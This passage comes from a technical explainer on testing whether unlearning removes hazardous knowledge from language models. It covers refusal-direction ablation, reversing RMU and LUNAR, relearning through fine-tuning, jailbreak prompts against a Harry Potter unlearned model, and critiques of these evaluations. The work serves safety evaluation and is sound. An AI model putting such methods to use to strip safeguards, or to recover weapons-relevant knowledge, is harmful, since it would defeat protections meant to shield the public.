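For the second question, $\mathbf{r} \cdot h$ = 11.8 and $h'$ = (1.92, −1.44). Ablating the original model's activations gives the same two points, so ablation removes the added vector completely. It also removes whatever the original activations had along $\mathbf{r}$, so the ablated points differ from the original ones. Ablation removes one of the two dimensions in this example, but one of 4,096 in Zephyr-7B.

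Ablation works in this example because unlearning added a vector to the activations and left them otherwise unchanged. If RMU training had reached zero loss, both questions would have the same activation, and ablation couldn't separate them again.

Testers usually ablate at every layer and token. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), which takes a direction from layer 40 of a model and removes it at all 80 layers, explains that later layers could otherwise write the component back. The same effect is possible without touching the activations, by editing each matrix $W$ that writes to the residual stream:

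$$W' = W - \mathbf{r}\mathbf{r}^{\top} W$$

An attacker can therefore save the ablated model as an ordinary set of weights and share it.

Ablation also can add little information to the model. A probe learns from labelled questions, and fine-tuning can teach a model new facts, but a single averaged vector can't contain the answers to hundreds of biology questions. If accuracy returns after ablation, the knowledge was almost certainly in the unlearned model's weights.

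### The refusal direction

The method comes from research on why chat models refuse harmful requests. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed the difference in mean activations between 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions at every layer and at several token positions after the instruction, which gave them one candidate vector for each layer and position.

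They chose the vector whose removal most reduced refusals on a small validation set, subject to three conditions. Adding the vector had to make the model refuse harmless requests, removing it had to leave the model's predictions on harmless requests almost unchanged, and it had to come from the first 80% of the layers. The last condition rules out vectors whose removal reduces refusals merely by blocking the word "I", which begins many of them.

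Removing the chosen vector nearly eliminated refusals, and adding it made a model refuse to list the health benefits of yoga. General ability barely changed, with MMLU scores moving by at most 1.4 points in the largest model of each family. Arditi and colleagues describe their work as an existence proof and say that their method of finding the direction is probably not the best.

Nobody doubted before the ablation that these models could write harmful text, but it is an open question whether an unlearned model still has the knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove.

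### Arditi and Chughtai's analysis of RMU

A month later, Arditi and Chughtai (2024) applied the method to RMU in *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, an informal note on a few days' work. They ran the original Zephyr-7B and its published RMU version on a handful of hazardous prompts and compared the last token's activations. These began to differ greatly at the output of layer 7, where RMU computes its loss, and the norm of the RMU model's activations suddenly became much larger there.

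Their explanation is that RMU floods the residual stream with "junk" when the context is hazardous and has almost no effect otherwise. This may also explain why linear probes recover so little from RMU models. Each layer rescales the residual stream before using it, so a very large junk vector shrinks everything else the layer receives. In the original Zephyr, Łucki and colleagues could decode correct answers with the logit lens at layer 19, about a dozen layers after the layer where RMU adds the junk. If the junk disrupts the layers in between, the RMU model never finishes computing the answer, so a probe can't recover it.

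To remove the junk, Arditi and Chughtai took the difference in means between the two models' activations on hazardous prompts. They computed one direction for biology and another for cybersecurity and ablated both together, although later papers describe the intervention as using a single direction.

Removing the direction made the RMU model coherent again. When prompted for an influenza mutation that makes the virus resistant to a certain antiviral drug, the original Zephyr outputs one, while the RMU model outputs "The" and a run of blank lines. The ablated model generates a fluent sentence stating that no such mutation is known. A model can therefore become coherent again without answering correctly, which is why the benchmark scores matter.

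On WMDP, ablation recovered about 71% of the lost accuracy in biology and about 45% in cybersecurity. Łucki and colleagues reported that this ablation raised the biology score from 29.9% to 54.2%.

Arditi and Chughtai concluded that RMU works at two levels. Adding junk to the activations is a shallow mechanism that ablation easily undoes, and they attributed the accuracy that did not return to a deeper mechanism. They suggested that the deeper mechanism depends on which weights RMU changes. In the MLP layers, RMU training alters what a neuron writes to the residual stream but not what makes it fire. A neuron that used to contribute useful information about viruses may now write junk whenever viruses come up. Ablation removes the junk but can't restore what the neuron used to write. Their preliminary checks of this idea were inconclusive.

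Later results make the deeper part look smaller. Łucki and colleagues recovered all of the lost biology accuracy by ablating a separate direction at each layer. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* reports that ablation raised an RMU model's accuracy from 28.0% to 61.2% on biology, compared with 64.5% for the original model, and from 28.6% to 39.8% on cybersecurity, compared with 44.3%. It therefore recovered 91% of the lost accuracy on biology and 71% on cybersecurity. No choice of direction could restore knowledge that RMU had overwritten, so most of the 29% missing earlier in biology was probably missing because the ablation was too coarse. More of the cybersecurity knowledge may have been overwritten.

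The mechanism may not be unique to RMU. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) describes a method that detects certain features in the activations and injects a large vector when they appear. The paper cites the RMU note and says its own method may work in the same way, by detecting a hazardous subject and then disrupting the computation.

### The reply from the RMU team

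One of RMU's developers replied to Arditi and Chughtai in the comments under the note. The developer wrote that the RMU paper was mostly about companies that let customers fine-tune a model through an API, which doesn't expose the weights. A customer might train hazardous knowledge into the model, but the company could then apply unlearning before serving it. The team had therefore examined only probing and GCG, an automated search for adversarial prompts. In a later comment, the team added that the paper does acknowledge that the method is vulnerable to attackers who have the weights, and includes experiments on this.

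This is a fair defence of RMU as a safeguard for a closed model, since a customer who sees only text and logits can't ablate anything. But it doesn't address whether the knowledge is still in the weights, which the team had also made claims about. In a version of their paper that describes CUT, RMU's forerunner, Li and colleagues trained linear probes on half of the WMDP questions and found accuracy only slightly above chance on the other half. They took this as a sign that the method does more than hide information superficially, but the ablation results on RMU show that this inference is unsafe.

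The developer also wondered whether RMU should count as unlearning or as a robust form of refusal. One of the note's authors replied that refusal is like a classifier in front of an intact capability, whereas unlearning is supposed to remove the capability itself. By that standard, most of what RMU does to Zephyr is closer to refusal.

### LUNAR and the rank-one edit

The unlearning method *LUNAR* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) should be even easier to undo in this way. It is meant to make a model say it can't answer, where other methods produce gibberish or invented facts. LUNAR averages a layer's MLP output over prompts that the model already declines to answer, such as questions about imaginary countries, and subtracts the average over the forget set. The resulting vector $\mathbf{v}$ points from "knows this" towards "can't answer". LUNAR then retrains only the MLP's output matrix, so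 that forget-set outputs shift by $\mathbf{v}$ and retain-set outputs stay the same.

Shen and colleagues derive a formula for the best such matrix, and it implies that the change is very simple. Let $H$ hold the inputs to the matrix, one row per token, and let $\mathbf{e}$ be a column with 1 for each forget-set token and 0 for each retain-set token. The new matrix $W'$ should satisfy $HW' \approx HW + \mathbf{e}\mathbf{v}^{\top}$. Leaving out a small stabilising term, the least-squares solution is

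$$W' = W + \mathbf{a}\mathbf{v}^{\top}, \qquad \mathbf{a} = (H^{\top}H)^{-1}H^{\top}\mathbf{e}.$$

The change $\mathbf{a}\mathbf{v}^{\top}$ is the product of a column and a row, so it has rank one. For a token with input $x$, it adds $(\mathbf{a} \cdot x)\,\mathbf{v}$ to the output. In effect, $\mathbf{a}$ detects forget-set text, and the layer responds by adding a multiple of $\mathbf{v}$. Because gradient descent finds the matrix in practice, the change is only approximately of rank one.

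Shen and colleagues report that LUNAR withstands attacks by someone with access to the weights. An unreviewed 2026 forum post disputes this. It describes a test of Llama-2-7B after LUNAR was used to make it unlearn part of PISTOL, a benchmark of invented legal contracts. The unlearned model answered about 5% of the forget-set questions correctly on the first try. The tester compared the original and unlearned weights, confirmed that the change was nearly rank one, and ablated its leading vector, which restored every forgotten answer.

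Someone with the original weights doesn't need to attack the unlearned model, but this result is useful as a diagnosis because it shows that LUNAR had removed nothing from that forget set. The post also describes an attack that doesn't use the original weights. At each of the 32 layers, the tester computed the difference between the model's mean activations on forget-set prompts it refused and on other prompts it answered. The difference stood out at layer 22, the layer LUNAR had changed, and its direction was almost identical to the true one (a cosine similarity of 0.988, where 1 means the same direction). Subtracting half of the component along this direction restored 45% of the answers, while stronger or weaker subtraction gave garbled text or fluent wrong answers. These results come from one model and one synthetic benchmark, with LUNAR applied at a single layer, and facts from ordinary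 training data may be harder to recover.

### What a failed ablation can mean

If accuracy stays low after ablation, the knowledge may be gone, but there are several other explanations. One is that no single direction is responsible. RMU and LUNAR both train toward a fixed vector. NPO's loss depends only on the output, so it doesn't favor a change along one direction. When Łucki and colleagues ablated individual layers of their NPO and DPO models, biology accuracy reached at most 38%, much lower than when they ablated every layer.

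Refusal may be less simple than the original result suggested. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found geometrically distinct directions for different kinds of refusal, although a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds still suppressed refusal broadly. An unlearning method could also deliberately spread its changes over many directions. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reports that ordinary RMU changes activations largely along their dominant directions, which makes the changes easy to reverse, and proposes a variant that uses minor directions instead. The variant is meant to resist fine-tuning, but spreading the change over many minor directions might also make ablating a single direction fail while the knowledge remains in the model.

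The tester may also have computed the wrong direction. In Zephyr, the activations at the start-of-text token and the first line breaks lie far from all others, and a few of these outliers can dominate an average. Without the original model, ablation worked only after Łucki and colleagues discarded such outliers. They also tried replacing the difference in means with the first principal component, the direction along which the collected activations vary most. On RMU this raised biology accuracy to 53.7% with questions in Zephyr's chat format, but only to 34.1% without it. A tester who tried only the plain format would have seen little sign of hidden knowledge.

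Finally, ablation can damage the model because it sets the component along $\mathbf{r}$ to zero, which the later layers may never normally receive. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) makes this point and reports that ablation made one model, Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, produce nonsense. In the two-dimensional example, the original activations average 2 along $\mathbf{r}$. Setting the component to 2 instead of 0 would turn (7, 10) into (0.88, 1.84), which is close to the original (1, 2).

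Testing the ablated model on MMLU helps detect such damage. When Łucki and colleagues ablated every layer of their NPO model for cybersecurity, its WMDP score fell to 23.4%, but its MMLU score also fell to 25.6%, which is about chance. The model was doing no better than guessing on general questions, so its low WMDP score wasn't evidence that it lacked cybersecurity knowledge. Ablating only layer 15 left MMLU at 55.4% and raised the WMDP score slightly, from 32.7% to 35.0%, compared with 42.6% for the original model. This failure to recover the original score is more informative, but the knowledge may have been lost or the ablation may have been too weak to recover it.

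## Fine-tuning an unlearned model to see what returns

Direction ablation works only if unlearning changed the activations in a way simple enough for a few vectors to undo. A fine-tuning attack doesn't need this assumption, because gradient descent finds whatever weight changes help recover the knowledge. This makes fine-tuning the most flexible of the tests, but training can also teach a model facts it had lost.

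### What to train on, and for how long

The tester can train on the forget set, on related text or on unrelated text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried the first and last of these on the same models. Their forget set was WMDP's collection of 24,453 biology papers, including some used to write the benchmark's questions. A higher score after training on those papers is poor evidence of hidden knowledge, because some of the answers are in the text. Their unrelated text was WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles that was also RMU's retain set. WikiText contains little about laboratory work with viruses, so if the score rises after training on it, the rise must come mostly from something else. Results from related text, such as ordinary medical articles, are harder to judge because nobody can say exactly how much a model could infer from it.

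Training budgets vary widely. O'Brien and colleagues listed the largest attacks in ten earlier papers that tried to bring out biological knowledge. The shortest ran for 8 steps, with at most 4 examples per step, and the longest for 3,000 steps of one example each. Their own attack took 10,000 steps of 16 texts each, about 305 million tokens. Łucki and colleagues needed only five examples to recover most of the biology accuracy lost to RMU. Results also depend on the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, so careful testers try several.

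Many testers save memory with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each weight matrix $W$, trains two thin matrices $B$ and $A$, and adds their product $BA$ to $W$. At rank 128, LoRA trains about one million numbers for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix instead of 17 million.

Suppose an unlearned model's score on WMDP biology rises from 30% to 50% after training on virology papers. The model may have regained access to knowledge that was still in its weights, or it may have learned the answers from the papers. It may also only have become better at multiple-choice questions, for instance by learning that the longest option is often correct. The recovery fraction $R$ counts all three as recovery.

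Łucki and colleagues' working criterion for failed unlearning allows only training data with little or no information about the lost subject, but testers have to judge how much counts as little. Some testers count the training steps until the score returns, reasoning that a model relearns hidden facts faster than it learns new ones. That is plausible, but a tester can't say whether 50 steps is fast without knowing how many steps a model that had never learned the material would need.

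### Training on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed an attack meant to rule out reteaching. They start from a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If unlearning has removed that fact, the final weights should look just as they would if the true year had been 1949, apart from the randomness of training. In symbols,

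$$I(U(\theta),\,Y) = 0,$$

where $\theta$ is the original model's weights, $U$ is the unlearning procedure, $Y$ is the true answer, and $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Nobody can calculate this for a real language model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack.

The attack called retraining on T, or RTT, uses a set of facts that the model knows and that don't imply one another. Knowing that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975, for example, doesn't help in dating the release of Pac-Man. Researchers apply unlearning to the whole set and then split it at random into a training part, $T$, and a test part, $V$. The attacker fine-tunes the unlearned model on $T$ and measures its accuracy on $V$. If unlearning hid all the facts by one mechanism, undoing it for $T$ should also undo it for $V$. If unlearning removed the facts, training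 on $T$ should leave accuracy on $V$ at chance.

Deeb and Roger built four datasets, each divided into five parts of 157 questions, with four parts for training and one for testing:

- Years has events of the 20th century and their dates.
- MMLU questions are grouped into broad subjects with little overlap, so that $T$ and $V$ come from different subjects.
- WMDP-Deduped keeps 785 of the benchmark's 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions, after an aggressive filter for near-duplicates and for questions that test the same skill.
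- Random Birthdays pairs invented names with random birth years, which the model first has to learn by fine-tuning.

Deeb and Roger ran most of their experiments on Llama 3 8B, using three unlearning methods. One was gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. The others were RMU and training the model on statements of the wrong answers. They tuned each method so that accuracy on the retained questions fell by no more than 5%. For unlearning, they had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as plain statements, but they retrained and tested the model with multiple-choice questions, so retraining couldn't succeed just by reversing the damage to one format.

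Gradient difference and RMU lowered the scores a lot, and training on wrong answers lowered them less. Retraining on $T$ brought accuracy on $V$ back close to its original level on all three datasets of facts learned in pretraining. Deeb and Roger report recovering at least 88% of the original accuracy for every method.

That 88% is the unlearned model's accuracy on $V$ after retraining divided by the original model's accuracy on $V$ after the same retraining, with nothing subtracted for guesses, so it differs from the recovery fraction $R$. If the retrained original scores 60%, an unlearned model that only guesses, with 25% accuracy, already gets 25/60, or 42%. A rate of 88% would mean the unlearned model scored 52.8%. If it had scored 30% before retraining, it would have regained 22.8 of the 30 missing points, or 76%. An advantage of the ratio is that any benefit from practising the question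 format should appear in both halves of the fraction, because the original model gets the same retraining.

Deeb and Roger used Random Birthdays to check their design. They retrained a model that had never seen any of the birthdays, and its best accuracy on $V$ was 31.2%. This is somewhat above the 25% expected from guessing, but they tried several learning rates, scored the model after every pass through the data and kept the best result, which usually raises a guessing model's score above that level. Their attack therefore teaches a model almost nothing about facts of this kind.

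Deeb and Roger also made a model that they knew still contained the unlearned facts. They taught it birthdays while freezing the second half of its layers, then unlearned them while freezing the first half. Unlearning never changed the weights that had learned the birthdays, so the facts were still there. Accuracy had fallen to 32%, and retraining raised it to 92%. Few tests of unlearning have been shown in this way to find knowledge known to be present. Deeb and Roger point out that linear probes on RMU models score poorly even though human-written prompts can still elicit the hazardous answers.

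Their results also suggest that unlearning looks more robust when a model learned the facts in a late round of fine-tuning than when it learned them in pretraining. TOFU and similar benchmarks fine-tune models on facts about invented authors, so resistance to relearning on these benchmarks may not carry over to virology knowledge learned in pretraining.

### Jogging the memory with public text

An attacker without a list of the forgotten facts can fine-tune the model on related public text. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, showed that a small amount of such text can be enough to bring back forgotten knowledge. An unlearned model trained on public medical articles gave harmful information about bioweapons, and another trained on general wiki articles about Harry Potter reproduced memorised text word for word. They tested the attack on three common benchmarks and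 concluded that current unlearning methods only suppress a model's outputs. O'Brien and colleagues list the team's 2024 version of the attack as using no more than 15 examples and 8 training steps.

The Harry Potter result is the more convincing of the two. A wiki article can teach a model who Hermione is, but a model has practically no chance of deriving or guessing the exact wording of a long passage from a plot summary. A model that produces the passage must already have had it in its weights. With the medical articles, it is harder to rule out that the model combined newly learned facts with general knowledge that unlearning was never meant to remove.

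### The objection that these tests are inconclusive

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), from Carnegie Mellon University, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, doubt many of the published recoveries of unlearned knowledge. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, they argue that the usual attacks can make unlearning look worse or better than it is, though they don't claim that unlearning works.

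Feng and colleagues' most direct experiment used a model that couldn't have known the answers. They turned TOFU into 2,000 multiple-choice questions, ten for each author, and chose Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU existed. They fine-tuned it on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions and tested it on others. Accuracy on the held-out questions rose significantly, although the model had nothing to recover. They attribute the rise to spurious correlations in the dataset. Some of it could also be ordinary inference, if questions about the same author appeared in both the training and test sets. Whatever the cause, a tester who saw the same rise in an unlearned model would have taken it for recovered knowledge.

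The format of the fine-tuning text also affected relearning. Feng and colleagues tested an NPO model that had unlearned WMDP biology from multiple-choice questions and an RMU model that had unlearned it from running text. They fine-tuned each on retain-set material in both formats. Relearning tended to need fewer examples when the format matched the one used for unlearning. A tester who doesn't know how the developer did the unlearning may therefore run an attack that fails, or that makes relearning seem to need more examples than it does.

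The same fine-tuned models were scored in two ways. One method takes the most probable answer letter. The other leaves the options out of the prompt and compares the average log-probability of each answer's text, given the question. The models tended to regain the original accuracy on WMDP biology when scored by letter but not when scored by text, and the shortfall was clearest for models unlearned with NPO. Fine-tuning may have taught the models to choose letters without restoring much knowledge, but text scoring is also the harder test and leaves less room for a recovery to show.

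Feng and colleagues extend the argument to prompts. Łucki and colleagues found a 100-token prefix that raised RMU's biology score to about 54%. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, 100 tokens can carry about $100 \times \log_2 32{,}000 \approx 1{,}500$ bits. Specifying the right option for 55% of 1,300 questions takes roughly $1{,}300 \times 2 \times 0.55 = 1{,}430$ bits, so the prefix could in principle contain the answers.

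This calculation gives the prefix's capacity but little information about its content. Łucki and colleagues optimised their prefix on fewer than ten questions, so there was no obvious way for it to pick up the answers to the others. To support their suspicion, Feng and colleagues overfitted a small Llama model on the whole benchmark and optimised a prefix on that model with seven questions. When they put the prefix in front of the questions for the original Llama, its score rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. A prefix can therefore raise the score of a model that was never unlearned, but it need not contain the answers to do so. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option gets 46% on WMDP biology, so a prefix that makes the model rely more on such cues might explain much of the rise.

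Feng and colleagues propose two principles. The first, minimal information injection, is that a test should add as little new information to the model as possible. They recommend that testers set and publish a limit on the amount added. The second, downstream task awareness, is that a test should cover the ways people will use the model, including free writing. They recommend reporting results across several formats.

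Deeb and Roger's design already satisfies much of the first principle. Their training facts don't imply the test facts, and on Random Birthdays they measured how much the attack improves a model that never learned the facts. They could not do the same for WMDP-Deduped, because Llama 3 had learned biology in pretraining. Removing near-duplicates also leaves cues such as the length of the options, and 628 practice questions might be enough for a model to learn some of them. The Years dataset best answers this objection because its options are four dates, such as 1971, 1973, 1975 and 1978, which leave few stylistic cues to exploit. Fine-tuning restored accuracy there too.

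Their design only partly meets the second principle, because both the retraining and the scoring used multiple-choice questions. How much this matters depends on the purpose of the test. If a model picks the right letter for the right reason, the fact is in its weights, even if it can't write it out. But a developer who wants to know how much the model would help someone in a laboratory needs written answers.

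### Comparing with a model that never knew

Giving the same fine-tuning to a control model that never had the knowledge can settle most of these disputes. The control has nothing to recover, so any gain it makes comes from the training text, the question format or cues in the options. If both models score 42% after fine-tuning, the test has given no evidence of hidden knowledge in the unlearned model. If the unlearned model scores 60% and the control 42%, the 18-point gap is hard to explain except by knowledge that survived unlearning.

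Comparing final scores is safer than comparing gains, because unlearning may disrupt a model so much that it can't use even the cues available to a model without the knowledge. The unlearned model then starts lower, and part of its gain comes only from repairing that disruption.

The obstacle is retraining, which the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) still calls infeasible for modern language models. Retraining is infeasible at the largest scale, but O'Brien and colleagues did something close to it with 6.9 billion parameters, about the size of Zephyr-7B. They pretrained several models from scratch under a $476,000 computing contract.

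Their filter starts from a list of 6,178 technical terms that Llama 3.3 70B extracted from the hazardous papers. The strong version drops every document with two or more of these terms, which is about 8% of the pretraining text. The weak version treats most of the text in the same way. In the last 50 billion of 550 billion tokens, however, it passes the flagged documents to a trained classifier and drops only those that the classifier also rejects. An unfiltered model with the same architecture and the same number of training tokens serves as the comparison. The accuracies before any attack were:

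| Training data | All biology questions | Shortcut questions | Robust questions | Scored by answer text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% | 36.3% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% | 26.8% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% | 24.4% |

The shortcut questions are the 405, out of 1,273, that three other language models all answered correctly when shown only the options. The remaining 868 are the robust questions. For the last column, O'Brien and colleagues left out questions that make no sense without the list of options, such as those with "both A and C" as an answer, and scored the text of each option separately.

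In the first column, a model that has seen almost none of the hazardous literature still gets about 40% on the full benchmark, which affects how nearly every WMDP result should be read. Zephyr gets only 30% after RMU, presumably because the scrambled activations block the shortcuts as well as the knowledge. A rise from 30% to 40% after an attack might therefore reflect no hazardous knowledge. The 38% that Łucki and colleagues got by ablating single layers of their NPO and DPO models falls in this range, though Zephyr's score without hazardous knowledge may not be exactly the same as the first column's. Recoveries to 54% or 62% are well above this range.

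The strong filter's 24.4% on answer text is at chance, which suggests that the filter worked and that most of the above-chance accuracy elsewhere comes from cues. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage that contained the answer, the filtered models used it well, so they weren't simply bad at biology or at reading.

To test how much practice with the question format raises scores, O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered and the weakly filtered model on 98,764 multiple-choice documents, after removing any with hazardous terms. On the robust questions, the unfiltered model gained 2.1 points and the weakly filtered model gained 2.0. These gains are reassuringly small, but both models' pretraining data already included many multiple-choice questions, and a model damaged by unlearning might gain more.

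Other results from the same models support the worry about cues. O'Brien and colleagues optimised small disturbances to the filtered models' activations to make the models answer 32 practice questions correctly. This raised their multiple-choice scores surprisingly far, but failed when the scoring used answer text. O'Brien and colleagues also trained models on biology papers that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had rewritten to be false, and the filtered models' scores often went up. The false papers couldn't have taught the models true answers, and O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the text made them better at exploiting shortcuts.

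O'Brien and colleagues also applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model. This method, which is related to RMU, trains the activations on hazardous text to point at right angles to the original ones. They then fine-tuned all the models on WikiText. The circuit-broken models quickly regained their biology scores, while the scores of the filtered models, which lacked the knowledge, didn't move. Since all the models got the same Wikipedia articles, neither new facts nor practice can explain the difference, so the circuit-broken models still had the knowledge.

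Training on the forget set was the harder test because that data contained material the filtered models could learn. They still resisted it for all 10,000 steps, while earlier safeguards typically fail within a few hundred. Their slow progress provides the missing baseline for relearning speed, since it shows that a model of this size without the hazardous knowledge learns slowly even when trained on the hazardous papers themselves.

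When facts are invented, it is easy to make a model that has never trained on them. *Open-MMUnlearning* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) builds a comparison with such a model into a benchmark for models that handle both images and text. This retain-only model comes from the same starting model as the unlearned one but never trains on the facts to be forgotten. Both models then train on those facts with a matched budget. If the unlearned model improves much more than the retain-only model, the earlier evaluation probably overestimated how much it had forgotten.

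Chen and colleagues also checked how well different scores separate models trained on the target facts from models that never were. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, accuracy on classification questions reached only 0.60. BLEU, which measures word overlap between the written answer and the correct one, reached 0.91. Even a good reference model is of limited use if the score barely distinguishes it from a model trained on the facts. The models in this experiment also learned the facts through fine-tuning, so Deeb and Roger's caution about late-learned knowledge applies.

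### When nothing comes back

A failed attack shows only that one recipe, with one budget, didn't restore the score. A different recipe might have. When Deeb and Roger attacked RepNoise, a method designed to resist fine-tuning, they searched many more learning rates and training lengths than usual and reached accuracy as high as from fine-tuning the original model. They also compared several ways of computing the training loss, and training on the question, the letter and the answer together restored the most accuracy. A tester who trained only on the letters might have concluded that the unlearning worked better than it did.

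Even a well-tuned attack can miss facts that are still in the weights. Retraining on some facts helps recover others only if unlearning hid them all in a similar way. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that an unlearning method could defeat their test by hiding each fact in a different part of the network, without removing any of them.

A broken model will also resist relearning. In a comparison by Chen and colleagues, plain gradient ascent scored 0.996 out of 1 on a group of tests that includes relearning and probing, the best result of any method. But the model's score for general usefulness fell from 0.421 before unlearning to 0.066 after it. The researchers suspect that the model had partly lost the ability to answer anything.

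A failed attack means more if the same settings recover facts deliberately hidden in another model, as in the experiment with frozen layers, and if the unlearned model learns the forget set no faster than a model that never knew it. Together, these results would be decent evidence that the knowledge is gone, or at least that fine-tuning can't recover it. They still wouldn't show that the model is safe to release. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that the 10,000 steps in their own result is not much in absolute terms, since anyone equipped to run 100 steps can run thousands more for little extra money. They expect good training data to be harder to get. The WMDP datasets and questions alone cost over $200,000 to make.

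## Eight tests of a model made to forget Harry Potter

Comparing probing with fine-tuning requires running both on the same unlearned model. *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (Lynch, Guo and colleagues, 2024) did this early on with the "Who's Harry Potter" model (WHP), which Eldan and Russinovich had trained to continue passages from the books with generic words. They had judged the model by the text it wrote and the probabilities of its next words. They acknowledged that more adversarial methods might bring out knowledge these tests missed, so they published the model and invited others to try.

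Lynch and colleagues first surveyed how 17 earlier works had evaluated unlearning. One used fine-tuning and two others looked for knowledge inside the model, but none did both. Lynch and colleagues ran both tests and six more on WHP, and compared it with the original model, Llama-2-7B-Chat.

### The Familiarity score

Six of the eight tests use a score called Familiarity, which Eldan and Russinovich introduced with the model. They gave GPT-4 passages of about 300 words from the books and had it write 300 prompts that someone who knew the story could continue. In one example, the prompt mentions an imposing building on Diagon Alley run by goblins. The original model continues with "Gringotts Wizarding Bank" and WHP with "the Academy of Magic".

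GPT-4 then grades each completion from 0 to 3, considering only references that the prompt doesn't already contain. Names or details unique to Harry Potter earn a 3. Typical themes, such as wizards, earn a 2 if nothing in the prompt hinted at them. A possible lucky guess earns a 1, and a completion with no sign of the books earns a 0. If $n_3$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of completions with grades 3 and 2, and $N$ is the number of all completions, then

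$$\text{Familiarity} = \frac{n_3 + 0.2\,n_2}{N}.$$

For example, if 24 of a model's 300 completions get grade 3 and 15 get grade 2, the model scores (24 + 3)/300 = 0.09. Lynch and colleagues report the same score for WHP. This is 77% below the original model's score, so the original model must have scored about 0.39.

These scores aren't comparable across papers. Eldan and Russinovich reported 0.290 for the same original model and 0.007 for the unlearned one, a drop of 98%. The grader may explain part of the difference. Eldan and Russinovich found GPT-4 inaccurate at grading and inspected their final model's completions by hand. To and Le (2025), in *Harry Potter is Still Here!*, tried the original grading instructions with a smaller model, GPT-4o mini, and only 28% of its positive grades were correct. Some of WHP's 0.09 could come from similar false positives.

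The grading instructions also don't require a completion to be true. A model that puts Hermione in the wrong Hogwarts house still earns a 3 for naming her, as long as the prompt didn't name her first.

### Changing the prompt

The simplest tests change only the prompts. Lynch and colleagues had GPT-4 translate them into Spanish and Russian. WHP and the original model both scored much lower than in English, and WHP still scored below the original. The unlearning therefore seems to extend to other languages, but the original scored too poorly in these two to support a firm conclusion.

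Lynch and colleagues also wrote two jailbreaks, prompts meant to get round a model's training. One told the model that it knew everything about Harry Potter, and the other asked for help on behalf of somebody whose grandmother used to read the books aloud. These raised WHP's score modestly, both in absolute terms and relative to the original model. Hints, either a summary of the series or the first few lines of the first book, did the same. They tried to keep the answers out of the summaries, but the summaries name Hogwarts, Voldemort and others, and a model could raise its score by repeating those names if the grader didn't count the summary as part of the prompt.

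Lynch and colleagues show most of their results only as bars in charts. A larger team that included all five of them later ran similar tests and published the numbers. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, give these Familiarity scores for the original model and for the WHP method:

| Prompts | Original | WHP method | Reduction |
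|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.533 | 0.044 | 92% |
| Spanish | 0.683 | 0.040 | 94% |
| Jailbreak | 0.463 | 0.059 | 87% |
| With a summary | 0.575 | 0.071 | 88% |
| With the opening lines of the first book | 0.705 | 0.037 | 95% |

Jailbreaks and summaries helped a little here too, but the opening lines raised only the original model's score. The original model also did better in Spanish than in English, the opposite of what Lynch and colleagues had found. Because the results are so inconsistent, the small gains from prompting are weak evidence of hidden knowledge.

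In the remaining prompt test, Lynch and colleagues checked whether unlearning did anything that an instruction couldn't. They told the original model to behave as if it knew nothing about Harry Potter, or to answer randomly because the user was hiding its knowledge from copyright lawyers. These instructions lowered its Familiarity, but not to WHP's level, and they barely affected WHP.

### Fine-tuning on the books

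For the fine-tuning attack, Lynch and colleagues trained WHP and the original on five-sentence excerpts from the first three Harry Potter books. One run used 800 sentences, about 1% of the series, and the other used 8,000, about 10%. They trained small LoRA adapters of rank 8 with a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ to simulate an attacker with little computing power. With batches of eight excerpts, one pass over the 8,000 sentences takes 200 training steps.

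The larger fine-tuning run raised WHP's Familiarity close to 0.39, the original model's score before any fine-tuning. WHP still scored lower than the original did after the same fine-tuning. WHP's recovery fraction is therefore near 100% when measured against the original's starting score, but lower when measured against the fine-tuned original.

The comparison with the fine-tuned original is fairer, because extra training on the books makes even a model that knows them well mention them more often. Eldan and Russinovich saw this when they trained their "reinforced model". Some of WHP's rise probably comes from this effect rather than from lost knowledge coming back.

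A more serious problem is that the training text came from the forget set. Lynch and colleagues note that the excerpts came from only three of the seven books, while a good Familiarity score requires knowledge of the whole series. But Dumbledore, Quidditch and Gryffindor appear throughout the series, and a model that had never seen these names could learn them from 8,000 sentences and score a 3 by using them. Under Łucki and colleagues' criterion, this recovery would therefore not be proof of failed unlearning.

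Lynch and colleagues had no control model pretrained without the Harry Potter books, which would have shown how much a model learns from the excerpts alone. To and Le used such a model of about the right size, ICLM-7B, as a reference for other measurements. The remaining gap between WHP and the fine-tuned original is also ambiguous, because WHP may have permanently lost some knowledge or may only have needed more training.

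### Asking trivia questions instead

Lynch and colleagues suspected that Familiarity was an easy test for WHP, so they used GPT-4 to help build a set of 1,239 trivia questions. In the short-answer version, the model replies in one sentence, and GPT-4 compares the reply with the right answer. In the two-choice version, the model picks A or B, and the position of the right answer is random.

The two-choice questions came with easy and hard wrong answers. Lynch and colleagues give these examples:

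| Question | Right answer | Easy wrong answer | Hard wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
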